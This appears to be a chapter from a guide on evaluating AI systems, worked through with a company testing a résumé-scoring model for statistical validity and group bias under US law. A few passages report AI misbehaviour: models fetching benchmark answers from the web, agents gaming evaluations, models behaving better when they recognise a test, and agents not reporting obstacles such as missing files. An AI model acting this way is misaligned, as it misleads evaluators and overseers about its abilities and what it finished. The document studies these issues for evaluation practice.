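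When comparing versions, the Network wants scoring to always stay the same but is more flexible about prompts, because a prompt written for version 1 may not work well with version 3. An analyst who wants to know whether version 3 can replace version 1 without other changes should keep the old prompt. To find out which version performs better at its best, the analyst should tune a prompt for each and report both.

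### Scoring, and how to check an automatic grader

Agreement is easy to score because a program can compare version 3's result with the recruiter's, but free text is harder. Suppose version 3 also writes a three-sentence summary of each application, and the company wants to know how many summaries contain a factual error. Reading 2,000 of them would take weeks, so the analyst has a second language model grade each summary against the application, using a rubric (a list of criteria for each grade).

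The company now has two systems that can be wrong. The Network advises evaluators to validate such a grader against human judgements on a representative sample. The analyst draws 200 summaries at random, and two people grade them without seeing the grader's answers and settle their disagreements. Imagine this result:

| | Grader finds an error | Grader finds no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People find an error | 12 | 8 | 20 |
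| People find no error | 4 | 176 | 180 |
| Total | 16 | 184 | 200 |

The grader and the people agree on 188 of 200 summaries, or 94 per cent, but the grader missed 8 of the 20 faulty summaries. Agreement is high mainly because most summaries are fine. Two graders who labelled summaries "error" at random, one for 10 per cent of them and the other for 8 per cent, would agree about 83.6 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for chance agreement by dividing the graders' improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible. Here it is (94 − 83.6) ÷ (100 − 83.6), or about 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement.

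A flawed grader can still be useful if its errors are known. Suppose it finds errors in 8 per cent of all 2,000 summaries. In the sample, people found errors in 10 per cent and the grader in 8 per cent, so the analyst adds the difference of 2 points and estimates that 10 per cent of all the summaries are faulty. This is the idea behind prediction-powered inference, which the Network suggests for making automatic grades more reliable. The correction is uncertain because it comes from only 200 summaries, and it applies only to text like that in the sample. The company needs a new sample whenever the grader, rubric or summary style changes.

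Model graders have some predictable biases. Carro and colleagues advise against using a grader from the same model family as the system under test, because models tend to favour their own output. They also warn that the order of two answers can affect which one the grader prefers. The analyst can present each pair in both orders and count only the consistent verdicts.

For agents, evaluators may also need to grade how a system reached its answer. NIST (2025) built a tool that has three models review the transcript of an agent's work for signs of cheating. Each model rates its confidence from 1 to 10 and justifies the rating, and NIST reported the cases that averaged at least 5. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a benchmark of agents that try to improve scientific machine-learning models, assigns the work, scoring and review to separate agents. The first has no access to the final test data,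 the second computes the score with a standard program, and the third looks for attempts to game the evaluation. The researchers checked the third agent against human judgement.

### Repeated runs and the pass rule

The protocol should specify how many times the system scores each application. If version 3 gives the same résumé 66 points on one run and 63 on the next, the applicant passes a threshold of 65 only on the first. Scoring each application once wouldn't show this variation. The company decides to score each of the 500 applications once for the main result and four more times to measure the variation.

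The last entry is the pass rule, which somebody with authority over the release signs before the test begins. The company requires agreement of at least 85 per cent, which could mean either the score on the test or the rate it can expect in future. It chooses the second meaning and writes that the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval must be at least 85 per cent.

Version 3 then agrees with the recruiters on 430 of the 500 applications, or 86 per cent. With a different 500 applicants the figure would have come out a little higher or lower. The usual estimate of this sampling error is:

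standard error = √(0.86 × 0.14 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.0155

The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 83 to 89 per cent. Over many tests, about 95 per cent of intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

The test therefore does not show whether version 3 meets the requirement, since the result is compatible with rates of both 84 and 88 per cent. If the company had left the rule vague, the project manager could now claim that a score of 86 per cent was a pass.

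A larger test would narrow the interval. If the rate stayed at 86 per cent, the lower end would reach 85 per cent with 1.96² × 0.86 × 0.14 ÷ 0.01² items, or about 4,600. That is more than two months of applications, and a recruiter would have to judge each one. Even then, if the true rate is 86 per cent, about half of all tests of that size would measure a slightly lower rate and fail. For a four-in-five chance of passing, the company would need more than 9,000 items. An analyst can do this calculation, called a power analysis, before the test. With one, the company would have known that 500 items could confirm the requirement only if version 3 agreed on at least 440.

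The company could collect more items, improve the system, or keep recruiters reading the applications below the threshold. It could also accept 83 per cent, but only for a reason it could have given before seeing the result.

The headline figure can also hide the errors that matter most. Suppose, as before, that recruiters would interview 100 of the 500 applicants. Version 3 could reach 430 by passing 60 of those 100 and rejecting 370 of the other 400, or by passing 85 and rejecting 345. It would reject 40 promising applicants in the first case and 15 in the second, without anyone reading their files. If the company cares about this, it should set a separate requirement for recall and plan the test accordingly. Only 100 of the 500 items count towards recall, so a result of 60 per cent would have an interval from about 50 to 70 per cent.

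### Whether agreement with recruiters measures merit

Even 99 per cent agreement would show only that version 3 makes nearly the same decisions as the recruiters. Agreement measures merit only as well as the recruiters judge it, and the test uses their decisions as the correct answers.

The second recruiter's 200 judgements give a first indication of how much agreement to expect. If the two recruiters agree on 88 per cent of applications, version 3's 86 per cent is close to the best anyone could expect, and a requirement of 95 per cent would reward a system for copying one person's habits. But if the recruiters agree on 97 per cent, version 3 is making many mistakes that a person would not.

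Agreement between recruiters is still not evidence that they are right, because they may share a mistake. Suppose they all mark down applicants with a career break, and that such breaks have no bearing on how people do the job. A system that also marks these applicants down scores well on the test. A fairer one that ignored the breaks would score worse. With more test items the company would measure the wrong thing more precisely. (Whether a shared habit falls more heavily on one group is a question for bias testing.)

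The company could instead use job performance a year after hiring. This is closer to what it wants to know, but it has performance records only for the people it hired, and managers' ratings have their own biases. A partial remedy is to interview a small random sample of applicants below the threshold each month and track the performance of those who get the job. Another is to give applicants a short piece of typical work and have staff grade it without seeing the résumé. Both cost more than counting agreements, which can push the company towards the easier measure. The Network warns that the decision to automate a test can favour constructs that a machine can easily score over the one that evaluators care about.

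The test also doesn't measure how the score affects recruiters, who see it before reading the application and may be swayed by it. To find out whether the system helps recruiters choose better people, the company would need an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without an AI system. NIST published draft guidance on such studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, on 24 November 2026 and is taking comments until 22 February 2027.

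Until it has such evidence, the company should claim only what it has measured, which is that version 3 agrees with its recruiters on about 86 per cent of applications. It should not claim that version 3 picks the best candidates.

### These items, or items like them

The interval from 83 to 89 per cent describes how version 3 would do on further applications like those in the test. It is too wide for the 500 applications themselves, because the company already knows those results and is unsure only whether version 3 would give the same ones if it scored the applications again.

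*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) formally distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the test's fixed set of items, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential items similar to them. The two have different margins of error, but people often report one number without saying which they mean.

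The five runs at the hiring company make the difference concrete. Suppose that version 3 always agrees with the recruiter on 410 applications and always disagrees on 50, and that the remaining 40 are like coin tosses. The average is still 430 of 500. The margins are then roughly as follows:

| | These 500 applications | Applications of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| One run each | ±1.2 points | ±3.0 points |
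| Five runs each | ±0.6 points | ±2.8 points |

Running the test five times halves the uncertainty about these 500 applications but hardly changes the uncertainty about future ones. Most of the uncertainty about future applications comes from which applicants happened to be in the test, and every run uses the same applicants. An analyst who treated the 2,500 results as separate applications would report a margin of about ±1.4 points and wrongly claim that version 3 had almost met the requirement.

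To separate the two sources of variation, Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. A simple model of this kind looks like this, where *p* is the chance that a system gets an item right:

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = ability of the system − difficulty of the item

The left side turns a probability between 0 and 1 into a number that can take any value. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is one half. The model is "mixed" because it treats each system's ability as a fixed quantity and the item difficulties as random draws from a larger population. A statistics program fits the model to several systems' results on all the items, estimating each ability, each difficulty and the spread of difficulties. Averaging *p* over that whole spread, including items not in the test, gives the generalized accuracy.

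Keller and colleagues tried this on simulated data and on 22 language models with three well-known benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (mostly reasoning puzzles) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in many languages). *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, says that the mixed models gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy to simple averaging, with narrower intervals. It also warns that two language models may differ significantly on the questions in a benchmark without differing significantly on similar questions in general. A buyer who picks the top-ranked model could therefore be relying on a lead that depends on which questions the benchmark's makers happened to choose.

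The method also helped to show what the benchmarks contain. Chemistry was the hardest subject in GPQA-Diamond for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels had little to do with how hard the questions were for the models. In BIG-Bench Hard, a set of models had the same average score, about 83 per cent, on two tasks but differed greatly in consistency between them. The models tended to get each word problem about small tables either consistently right or consistently wrong, but when judging logical arguments they were more likely to get the same question right on one run and wrong on another.

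The narrower intervals depend on more assumptions. With a single system and one run per item, the hiring company would have too little data to separate ability, difficulty and chance, so it should include versions 1 and 2 or use the repeated runs. Statistical methods also can't determine what "applications of this kind" means. If the 500 applications came from March, they are weak evidence of how the system will perform in July, when many applicants have just left university.

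### Success every time, or only on average

The 40 applications whose results varied by chance between runs make up 8 per cent of the test. At 2,000 applications a month, about 160 people would pass or fail depending on which run they got. The average of 86 per cent does not show this.

Inconsistency is a bigger problem for agents, because they act on their results. Take two agents that each succeed in 80 per cent of attempts. One always succeeds on 80 of 100 tasks and always fails on the other 20, so its owner can learn not to give it those 20. The other has an 80 per cent chance of success on every task. The share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in all of five attempts is 80 per cent for the first agent and 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, for the second. Researchers write this measure as pass^k, for *k* attempts. Another measure, pass@k, counts a task as solved if any one of the *k* attempts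 succeeds, which gives the second agent nearly 100 per cent over five attempts. Both measures are useful, but evaluators have to state which one they are reporting.

Rabanser and colleagues measured this for 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 26 sound τ-bench tasks and 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on work such as browsing and handling files. Each agent attempted each task five times. They scored consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful attempts. An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times in five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times in five.

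Accuracy rose considerably over the two years, but consistency stayed low for all the models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task. An overall score that also covers robustness and predictability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

To test robustness, Rabanser and colleagues reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random. Most agents handled the tool failures well, but many still did worse when the same request was worded differently. The researchers also asked the agents how confident they were. Newer models' stated confidence was closer to their average success rate. On GAIA, however, it was no better at distinguishing failed tasks from successful ones, so an organisation could not rely on the agents to pass doubtful tasks to a person.

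The study covers two benchmarks, with one way of building the agent for each, and none of the models released since mid-2026. Its designers acknowledge that the overall score also depends on how they chose to weight the parts. The most important finding for a test protocol, that accuracy and consistency can diverge, does not depend on the weights. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton researchers who drew on this work told NIST that its draft presents the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. Their case is strong for an agent that issues refunds unattended, but weaker for one whose drafts a person always checks. Rabanser and colleagues also say that an agent with a 90 per cent success rate might be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

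### Leaked items and private test sets

A test result loses its meaning if the system has seen the answers. Public benchmarks are on the internet, where developers collect training data, so they may train a model on the test items by accident. An agent with web access can also look answers up during the test. NIST searched the transcripts of its own evaluations on Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity tasks, and found three cases where GPT-5 solved a task with an answer from the web and one case where o3 did. It found none for the other models, all from 2025 or earlier. Evaluators can cut off internet access when the task does not need it, and search the transcripts when it does.

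Another remedy is to keep the items secret. NIST announced a programme for this on 27 July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST tests them on data that no developer has seen and publishes the results. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page lists three initial subjects: quantum dots, genomics data and events in videos. Outside organisations can contribute data and learn how leading models perform on it. NIST plans to expand the programme in four phases, starting with very few outside tests and models. For now, NIST warns against assuming that models that do well on its tasks will do similarly well on new ones.

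Keeping test items secret prevents outsiders from checking them. Researchers found the errors in τ-bench because they could read its tasks. A private set can also leak through use, since an evaluator has to send the questions to the vendor's servers if the vendor runs its model there. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to build trust in tests on proprietary benchmarks.

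The hiring company's 500 applications are already private, but reusing them makes the scores less reliable. Each time the company tests a new version on them and keeps the changes that raised the score, it fits the system a little more closely to those 500 people. The company should replace the set regularly and log every use.

### Systems that change after the test

A result applies to the system the evaluator tested. The hiring company may later change the threshold, the prompt or the software that converts résumés to text, and the vendor may change the model or how it is served. A sensible protocol states in advance which changes require which new tests.

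| Change after the test | What the company should do |
|---|---|
| Threshold moves from 65 to 60 | Recalculate agreement and recall from the stored scores |
| New résumé converter | Score the same applications again and look at every result that changes |
| New prompt or a new version of the vendor's model | Repeat the full test, preferably on new items |
| First applications for a new kind of job | Collect and judge applications for that job |

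The company may not notice a change on the vendor's side. The Network notes that providers can serve a degraded model, for instance after compressing its parameters or misconfiguring the software around it, and that averages may not reveal this. As a check, the company can score the same 50 applications every week. A sudden shift in the scores would be a reason to call the vendor and rerun the full test.

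### Models that recognise a test

External validity depends on a system behaving the same way in a test as in use, which is doubtful if the model can distinguish the two. According to the Network, a model's behaviour may change when something in the input suggests an evaluation. Some models mention such cues in their written reasoning, and evaluators should report these mentions along with the scores. A lack of mentions is only weak evidence that the cues had no effect, since a model may react to them without mentioning them, and researchers do not yet have a good way to measure this.

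OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But the system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the model behaving better when it knows it is being tested, but these two findings alone don't show how much, if any.

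OpenAI also found that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Evaluators should check the files or records that an agent was supposed to produce, because anyone who relies on the agent's own account would count some unfinished tasks as done.

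The hiring company can easily test for both problems. It can add unmarked test applications to the live queue and compare their scores with those from the formal test. It can also include 20 applications with an attachment that will not open and count how often version 3 reports the fault instead of just scoring the rest of the application.

### Results that state their conditions

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, about its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network for testing models' cybersecurity capabilities. Both models compromised the network without human help in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. These results alone do not show that anyone with access to the models could break into any well-run company.

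The Institute also stated three conditions. The models' safeguards were off, so the result measures what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get them to do. There were no active defenders, so the test doesn't show whether a security team would have noticed and stopped the models. A set-up error gave the models more access at the start than planned, so their performance from the intended starting point is unknown.

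Switching off safeguards is good elicitation when a test is meant to measure what a model can do. The set-up error was an accident, and readers can allow for it only because the Institute disclosed it. The result is still important despite these conditions, and the Institute considers it support for OpenAI's own "Critical" cybersecurity rating of both models.

The hiring company's report needs the same kind of detail, even if the stakes are lower. It should record that version 3 ran with a threshold of 65 on 500 applications from a single month, that recruiters judged them without seeing the scores, and that the applications covered only office and warehouse jobs. If the résumé converter failed on 12 files and the analyst left them out, the report should include that, because in live use those 12 people would still get a score.

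## Bias testing: comparing how groups are treated

Version 3's 86 per cent agreement with recruiters is an average over all applicants, so agreement could be much lower for one group than another. Bias testing checks for such differences. An analyst can compare the system's results for two groups, such as women and men, or change a detail in an application that indicates the applicant's group and see whether the score changes.

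Researchers have proposed many measures for comparing how a system treats different groups, and the same system can be fair by one measure and unfair by another. The company therefore has to decide what it means by fair treatment before it can interpret the result.

### The four-fifths guideline

In one month 1,200 women and 800 men apply, and version 3 passes 240 of the women and 208 of the men. The selection rate, which is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, is 20 per cent for women and 26 per cent for men. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives the selection-rate ratio:

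selection-rate ratio = 20% ÷ 26% ≈ 0.77

Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The principle is that a hiring practice should not exclude one group more than another unless the job requires it, whatever the employer intended. A ratio of 0.77 is therefore a reason to investigate version 3, but it does not settle whether the system is unfair or unlawful.

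The analyst should also check whether the gap could be chance. If women and men really had the same selection rate, the best estimate of it would be 448 ÷ 2,000, or 22.4 per cent, and the gap between the groups would have this standard error:

standard error = √(0.224 × 0.776 × (1 ÷ 1,200 + 1 ÷ 800)) ≈ 0.019

The 6-point gap is 3.2 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in fewer than two months out of a thousand. With a tenth of the data, 24 of 120 women and 21 of 80 men might pass. The ratio would be almost the same, at 0.76, but the gap would be only about one standard error. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about 30 per cent of the time. A small employer can therefore fall below four-fifths by chance. At a very large employer, a gap can be certainly real but too small to matter much.

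The overall ratio can also mislead if women and men apply for different jobs. Suppose 600 women and 160 men applied for office jobs, where 10 per cent of each group passed, and 600 women and 640 men applied for warehouse jobs, where 30 per cent of each group passed. The totals are still 240 women and 208 men, and the ratio is 0.77, although women and men passed at the same rate for each kind of job. The company should calculate the ratio for each kind of job as well. The rest of this example assumes that the analyst has done so and found the gap in both kinds.

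### Error rates, precision and swapped names

The selection-rate ratio takes no account of who was suitable. To include that, the company has recruiters judge all 2,000 applications without seeing the scores. They would interview 240 of the women and 160 of the men, which is 20 per cent of each group. Version 3 passes 156 of these women and 128 of these men. If "suitable" means that a recruiter would interview the person, the results are:

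| Measure | Formula | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | passed ÷ all applicants | 20% | 26% |
| Missed positives | suitable but rejected ÷ all suitable | 35% | 20% |
| False positives | unsuitable but passed ÷ all unsuitable | 8.8% | 12.5% |
| Precision | suitable and passed ÷ all passed | 65% | 61.5% |

The equal error rates test requires the missed-positive and false-positive rates to be the same for both groups. It is based on equality of opportunity, the moral idea that equally suitable people should have the same chance. Version 3 fails badly because it is much more likely to reject a suitable woman than a suitable man. The 15-point difference is more than three standard errors.

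Equal precision requires that people who pass be equally likely to be suitable, whichever group they belong to. If the women who passed were suitable far more often than the men who passed, the system would seem to hold women to a higher standard. Here the difference is 3.5 points, which chance could easily produce, so a company that tested only precision would find nothing wrong.

In a name-swap test, the analyst changes only the name, or another group marker such as a pronoun, and scores the application again:

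effect of the name = score with a man's name − score with a woman's name

This expresses equal treatment, the idea that sex should make no difference to the decision on an otherwise identical application. It most closely matches the US legal concept of disparate treatment. The selection-rate ratio relates to disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages one group more than others.

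### Why the measures conflict

Recruiters found the same share of women and men suitable, so a better system could in principle have equalised every measure in the table. If the shares of suitable applicants, called base rates, differ between groups, a system that makes mistakes cannot equalise all the measures.

Suppose that in a later month recruiters judge 30 per cent of the 800 men suitable and 20 per cent of the 1,200 women. That happens to be 240 people in each group. Engineers have adjusted the system so that precision is 60 per cent and missed positives are 30 per cent for both women and men. The calculation then runs as follows:

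1. The system passes 70 per cent of the suitable people, which is 168 women and 168 men.
2. Those 168 have to be 60 per cent of everyone who passes, so 280 women and 280 men pass.
3. In each group, 112 of the people who pass are unsuitable.
4. There are 560 unsuitable men and 960 unsuitable women. The false-positive rate is 112 ÷ 560, or 20 per cent, for men and 112 ÷ 960, or 11.7 per cent, for women.

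An unsuitable man is now much more likely to get through than an unsuitable woman, and no further adjustment can remove the difference while the other two measures stay equal at these values. The selection rates are 35 and 23.3 per cent, so the system also falls below the four-fifths guideline. The same steps with letters, where *p* is the base rate, give the general relationship:

false-positive rate = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × (1 − missed-positive rate)

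If precision and missed positives are the same in two groups, the last two factors are the same, and only *p* can differ. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in 2017, during a dispute about COMPAS, a program that US courts used to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than White ones to have been labelled high-risk. The program's maker replied that a high score meant about the same risk for both groups. Both claims could be true because the groups' recorded reoffending rates differed.

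Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They considered three conditions: a score of 70 per cent means a 70 per cent chance in every group, the average score of suitable people is the same in every group, and the average score of unsuitable people is the same in every group. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect.

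### Choosing a measure

One response to the impossibility result is to consider whom each error harms. In court, a false positive can lead to jail for someone who would not have reoffended. In résumé screening, a false positive gives an applicant an interview they would not otherwise have had, while a missed positive denies a suitable person the chance of a job. The hiring company therefore has good reason to prioritize equal missed-positive rates across groups, a standard computer scientists call equal opportunity.

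The philosopher Brian Hedden doubts that unequal error rates are unfair in themselves. He imagines people in two rooms, each carrying a coin with a known bias. A program predicts heads or tails from each coin's bias and ignores the room. No prediction could be better or more impartial, yet the error rates differ because the rooms have different mixes of coins. Hedden thinks such cases rule out every fairness requirement except that a score mean the same in every group. The argument is strong where the true probabilities are known, but the hiring company has only its recruiters' opinions, and those may be the source of the problem.

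If the recruiters wrongly mark down career breaks, as in the earlier example, and more women than men have taken one, a system that copies the recruiters exactly will turn away women for a bad reason. It will still pass every test based on the recruiters' judgements. The selection-rate ratio doesn't use those judgements, so it could reveal the gap. When the company doubts its labels, it should give the ratio more weight and look for better evidence of suitability, such as a short work test.

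A third reply is that the company can reduce the conflict by making its predictions more accurate. If precision were 90 per cent and the model missed 10 per cent of positives, the false-positive rates in the example would be 4.3 and 2.5 per cent, a gap of less than 2 points instead of 8. Better prediction would not, however, correct prejudice in the labels.

This company could sensibly use the ratio as a monthly alarm, treat unequal missed positives between groups as a reason to block a release, and use name swaps to look for a cause. It should write the measures and their limits into the pass rule.

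### Experiments on language models that screen résumés

Most of the experimental evidence comes from name swaps. In a well-known type of field experiment, researchers send employers matched fictitious applications. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, replaced the employers with 14 language models. They built four pairs of profiles for each of 6,006 real entry-level job postings in the US. The profiles in each pair had the same education and work history, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a first call.

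Only pairs with two different answers show a preference. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, answered yes only to the White name in 953 pairs and only to the Black name in 443. Over all 24,024 pairs, this is a gap of 2.12 percentage points, slightly larger than the 1.6 points that Kline, Rose and Walters found within employers when they sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US firms.

Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and the other four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. On gender, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues suspect that changes in the later stages of training explain the reversal, but they did not test this. The newest model they tested dates from April 2026,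 and they switched off written reasoning in the GPT-5 models.

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) tested a different task, salary estimation, and got a different result. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymised résumés, one female and one male for each of six racial or ethnic groups. The candidate's career, schooling and skills stayed the same, but the versions differed in name, title, pronouns, affiliations and a few descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Five models estimated a salary for every version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert.

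Every model gave the male versions a higher average estimate in both roles, by 0.98 to 2.82 per cent. Because the descriptive words differed too, the researchers ran a further test on 300 résumés with four models, varying the name, title and pronouns separately from the descriptive words. The descriptive words alone raised the estimate for men in all eight combinations of model and role. The name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect in four of the eight, where they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap. Differences by race were less consistent across models.

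So models that favour women when choosing whom to call may still assign a lower value to the same work when a woman has done it. The two studies used different prompts and only some of the same models, so there may be other explanations. Even so, a company that uses one model for both screening and pay should test each use separately.

Test results also depend on the prompt. According to Keita and colleagues, a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks found that simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic context. The resulting gaps in interview rates reached 12 points and favoured Black and female candidates. In another 2025 study, An and colleagues had a GPT model score about 361,000 résumés. It scored women higher and Black men lower, a pattern that comparing by race alone or sex alone could obscure.

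*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognise the better candidate, which name swaps do not measure. Many models could not do so consistently, and equal treatment of groups has limited value if a model cannot tell good applications from weak ones. When two candidates were equally qualified, the models did not reliably decline to choose, and they selected people from different demographic groups at different rates.

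These results make an older, much-quoted study look dated. In 2024 Wilson and Caliskan tested three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a program can rank résumés by their similarity to a job description. The models favoured White-associated names in 85.1 per cent of tests and female-associated names in only 11.1 per cent. These percentages show how often a group came out ahead, not by how much. They also come from a kind of model that works quite differently from one that reads an application and writes an answer.

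### From artificial tests to real applicants

None of these experiments checked whether a gap measured on artificial résumés also appeared among an employer's real applicants. They are good evidence that a name can change a model's output, but they don't reliably show how many people a particular employer has wrongly turned away. The direction of the effect depends on the model, the task and the prompt, and fine-tuning on 60,000 past decisions may also have changed it. The hiring company therefore cannot infer version 3's bias from a published result, even one about the model it bought.

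Some of what looks like bias is noise. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of AI hiring systems, cites a study by Vohra and Ravikiran in which ties and candidate order affected results about as much as the demographic differences did. Version 3 scores applicants one at a time, which avoids order effects, but its scores still vary between runs.

The company can run a more relevant test on its own system. The analyst takes the month's 2,000 applications, makes one version of each with a typical man's name and another with a typical woman's name, and scores both with the live prompt and threshold. Suppose 70 applications pass only with the man's name and 30 pass only with the woman's. If the differences were random, the two counts should be about equal, so a gap of 40 is unlikely to be chance. It means the pass rate is 2 percentage points higher with a man's name.

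The gap among real applicants was 6 points. Changing the names would close about a third of it, so the other 4 points must come from something else in the applications, which might be a real difference in experience or a penalty for career breaks in version 3. A test that finds no effect of names would not rule out such a penalty. Equal selection rates would not rule out an effect of names either, because a preference for women's names could offset a penalty for career breaks.

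Researchers use large pools of names because a handful can carry associations with class or age as well as sex. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and gender. Keita and colleagues also checked whether models recognised the group each version was meant to signal. Four models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time but the White versions only 8 per cent of the time, mostly because they answered that they could not tell.

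### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City requires bias tests for automated tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions on hiring and promotion. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it every year for race and gender bias, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The auditor calculates selection rates, or the equivalent for scores, by sex, by race or ethnicity and by combinations of the two, then divides each rate by the highest.

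The law sets no ratio that a tool has to reach. According to Pivot Point Security (2026), a compliance consultancy, it also does not specify what an employer should do if the audit finds bias, and penalties are $500 to $1,500 per violation. Lawmakers evidently hoped that publicity would lead employers to address any bias. For that to work, applicants, journalists or regulators have to be able to find the audits.

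*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. This does not show that the other employers broke the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether their system is covered. When an audit is missing, an outsider cannot tell whether the employer uses no such tool, believes its tool falls outside the law, or is ignoring the law. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, on the same project, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the notices and audits.

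In an audit published in December 2025, the State Comptroller called enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post an audit, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted.

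The city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts more aggressive enforcement by the department in general. But the law's first two years revealed little about whether mandatory testing makes hiring fairer, because few audits were visible, employers with poor results had a motive to decide that the law did not apply to them, and nobody compared hiring before and after. They did show that a duty to test is hard to enforce when employers decide for themselves whether they have it.

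### The law in late 2026

In the US, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In a disparate-impact case, the applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

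The federal government has largely stopped supporting such cases. In June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion that calls the Uniform Guidelines unconstitutional. It argues that liability for unequal results alone pushes employers to make decisions by race. The opinion would treat hiring tests as job-related by default and would use statistical disparities mainly as evidence of intentional discrimination. It does not address age discrimination, which a separate law covers.

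The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, plans to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines. Its agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. The federal personnel office, OPM, has already removed references to the guidelines from its own regulations. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission will also stop bringing discrimination cases based on disparate impact.

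The statute has not changed. Private lawsuits and state-law claims remain possible, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out. In June a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells AI screening software to many large companies, must face class-action claims that it discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. California's regulators are also scrutinizing hiring tools more closely, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026). The hiring company would be unwise to stop testing just because federal agencies have turned away from disparate impact.

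The dispute is about what disparities are evidence of. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the disparate-impact rules. Burrows argues that any screening device should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires, and that AI can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot explain. This argument is strong for language models, since a fine-tuned model can penalise career breaks without anyone intending it. The Justice Department's worry also has some merit, because the quickest way to fix a ratio is to treat people differently by group.

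US law forbids employers from using different cut-off scores for women and men, so the company cannot close the gap by lowering the threshold to 62 for women. It can find out which feature causes the gap, check whether that feature is relevant to the job, and stop using it for all applicants if it isn't.

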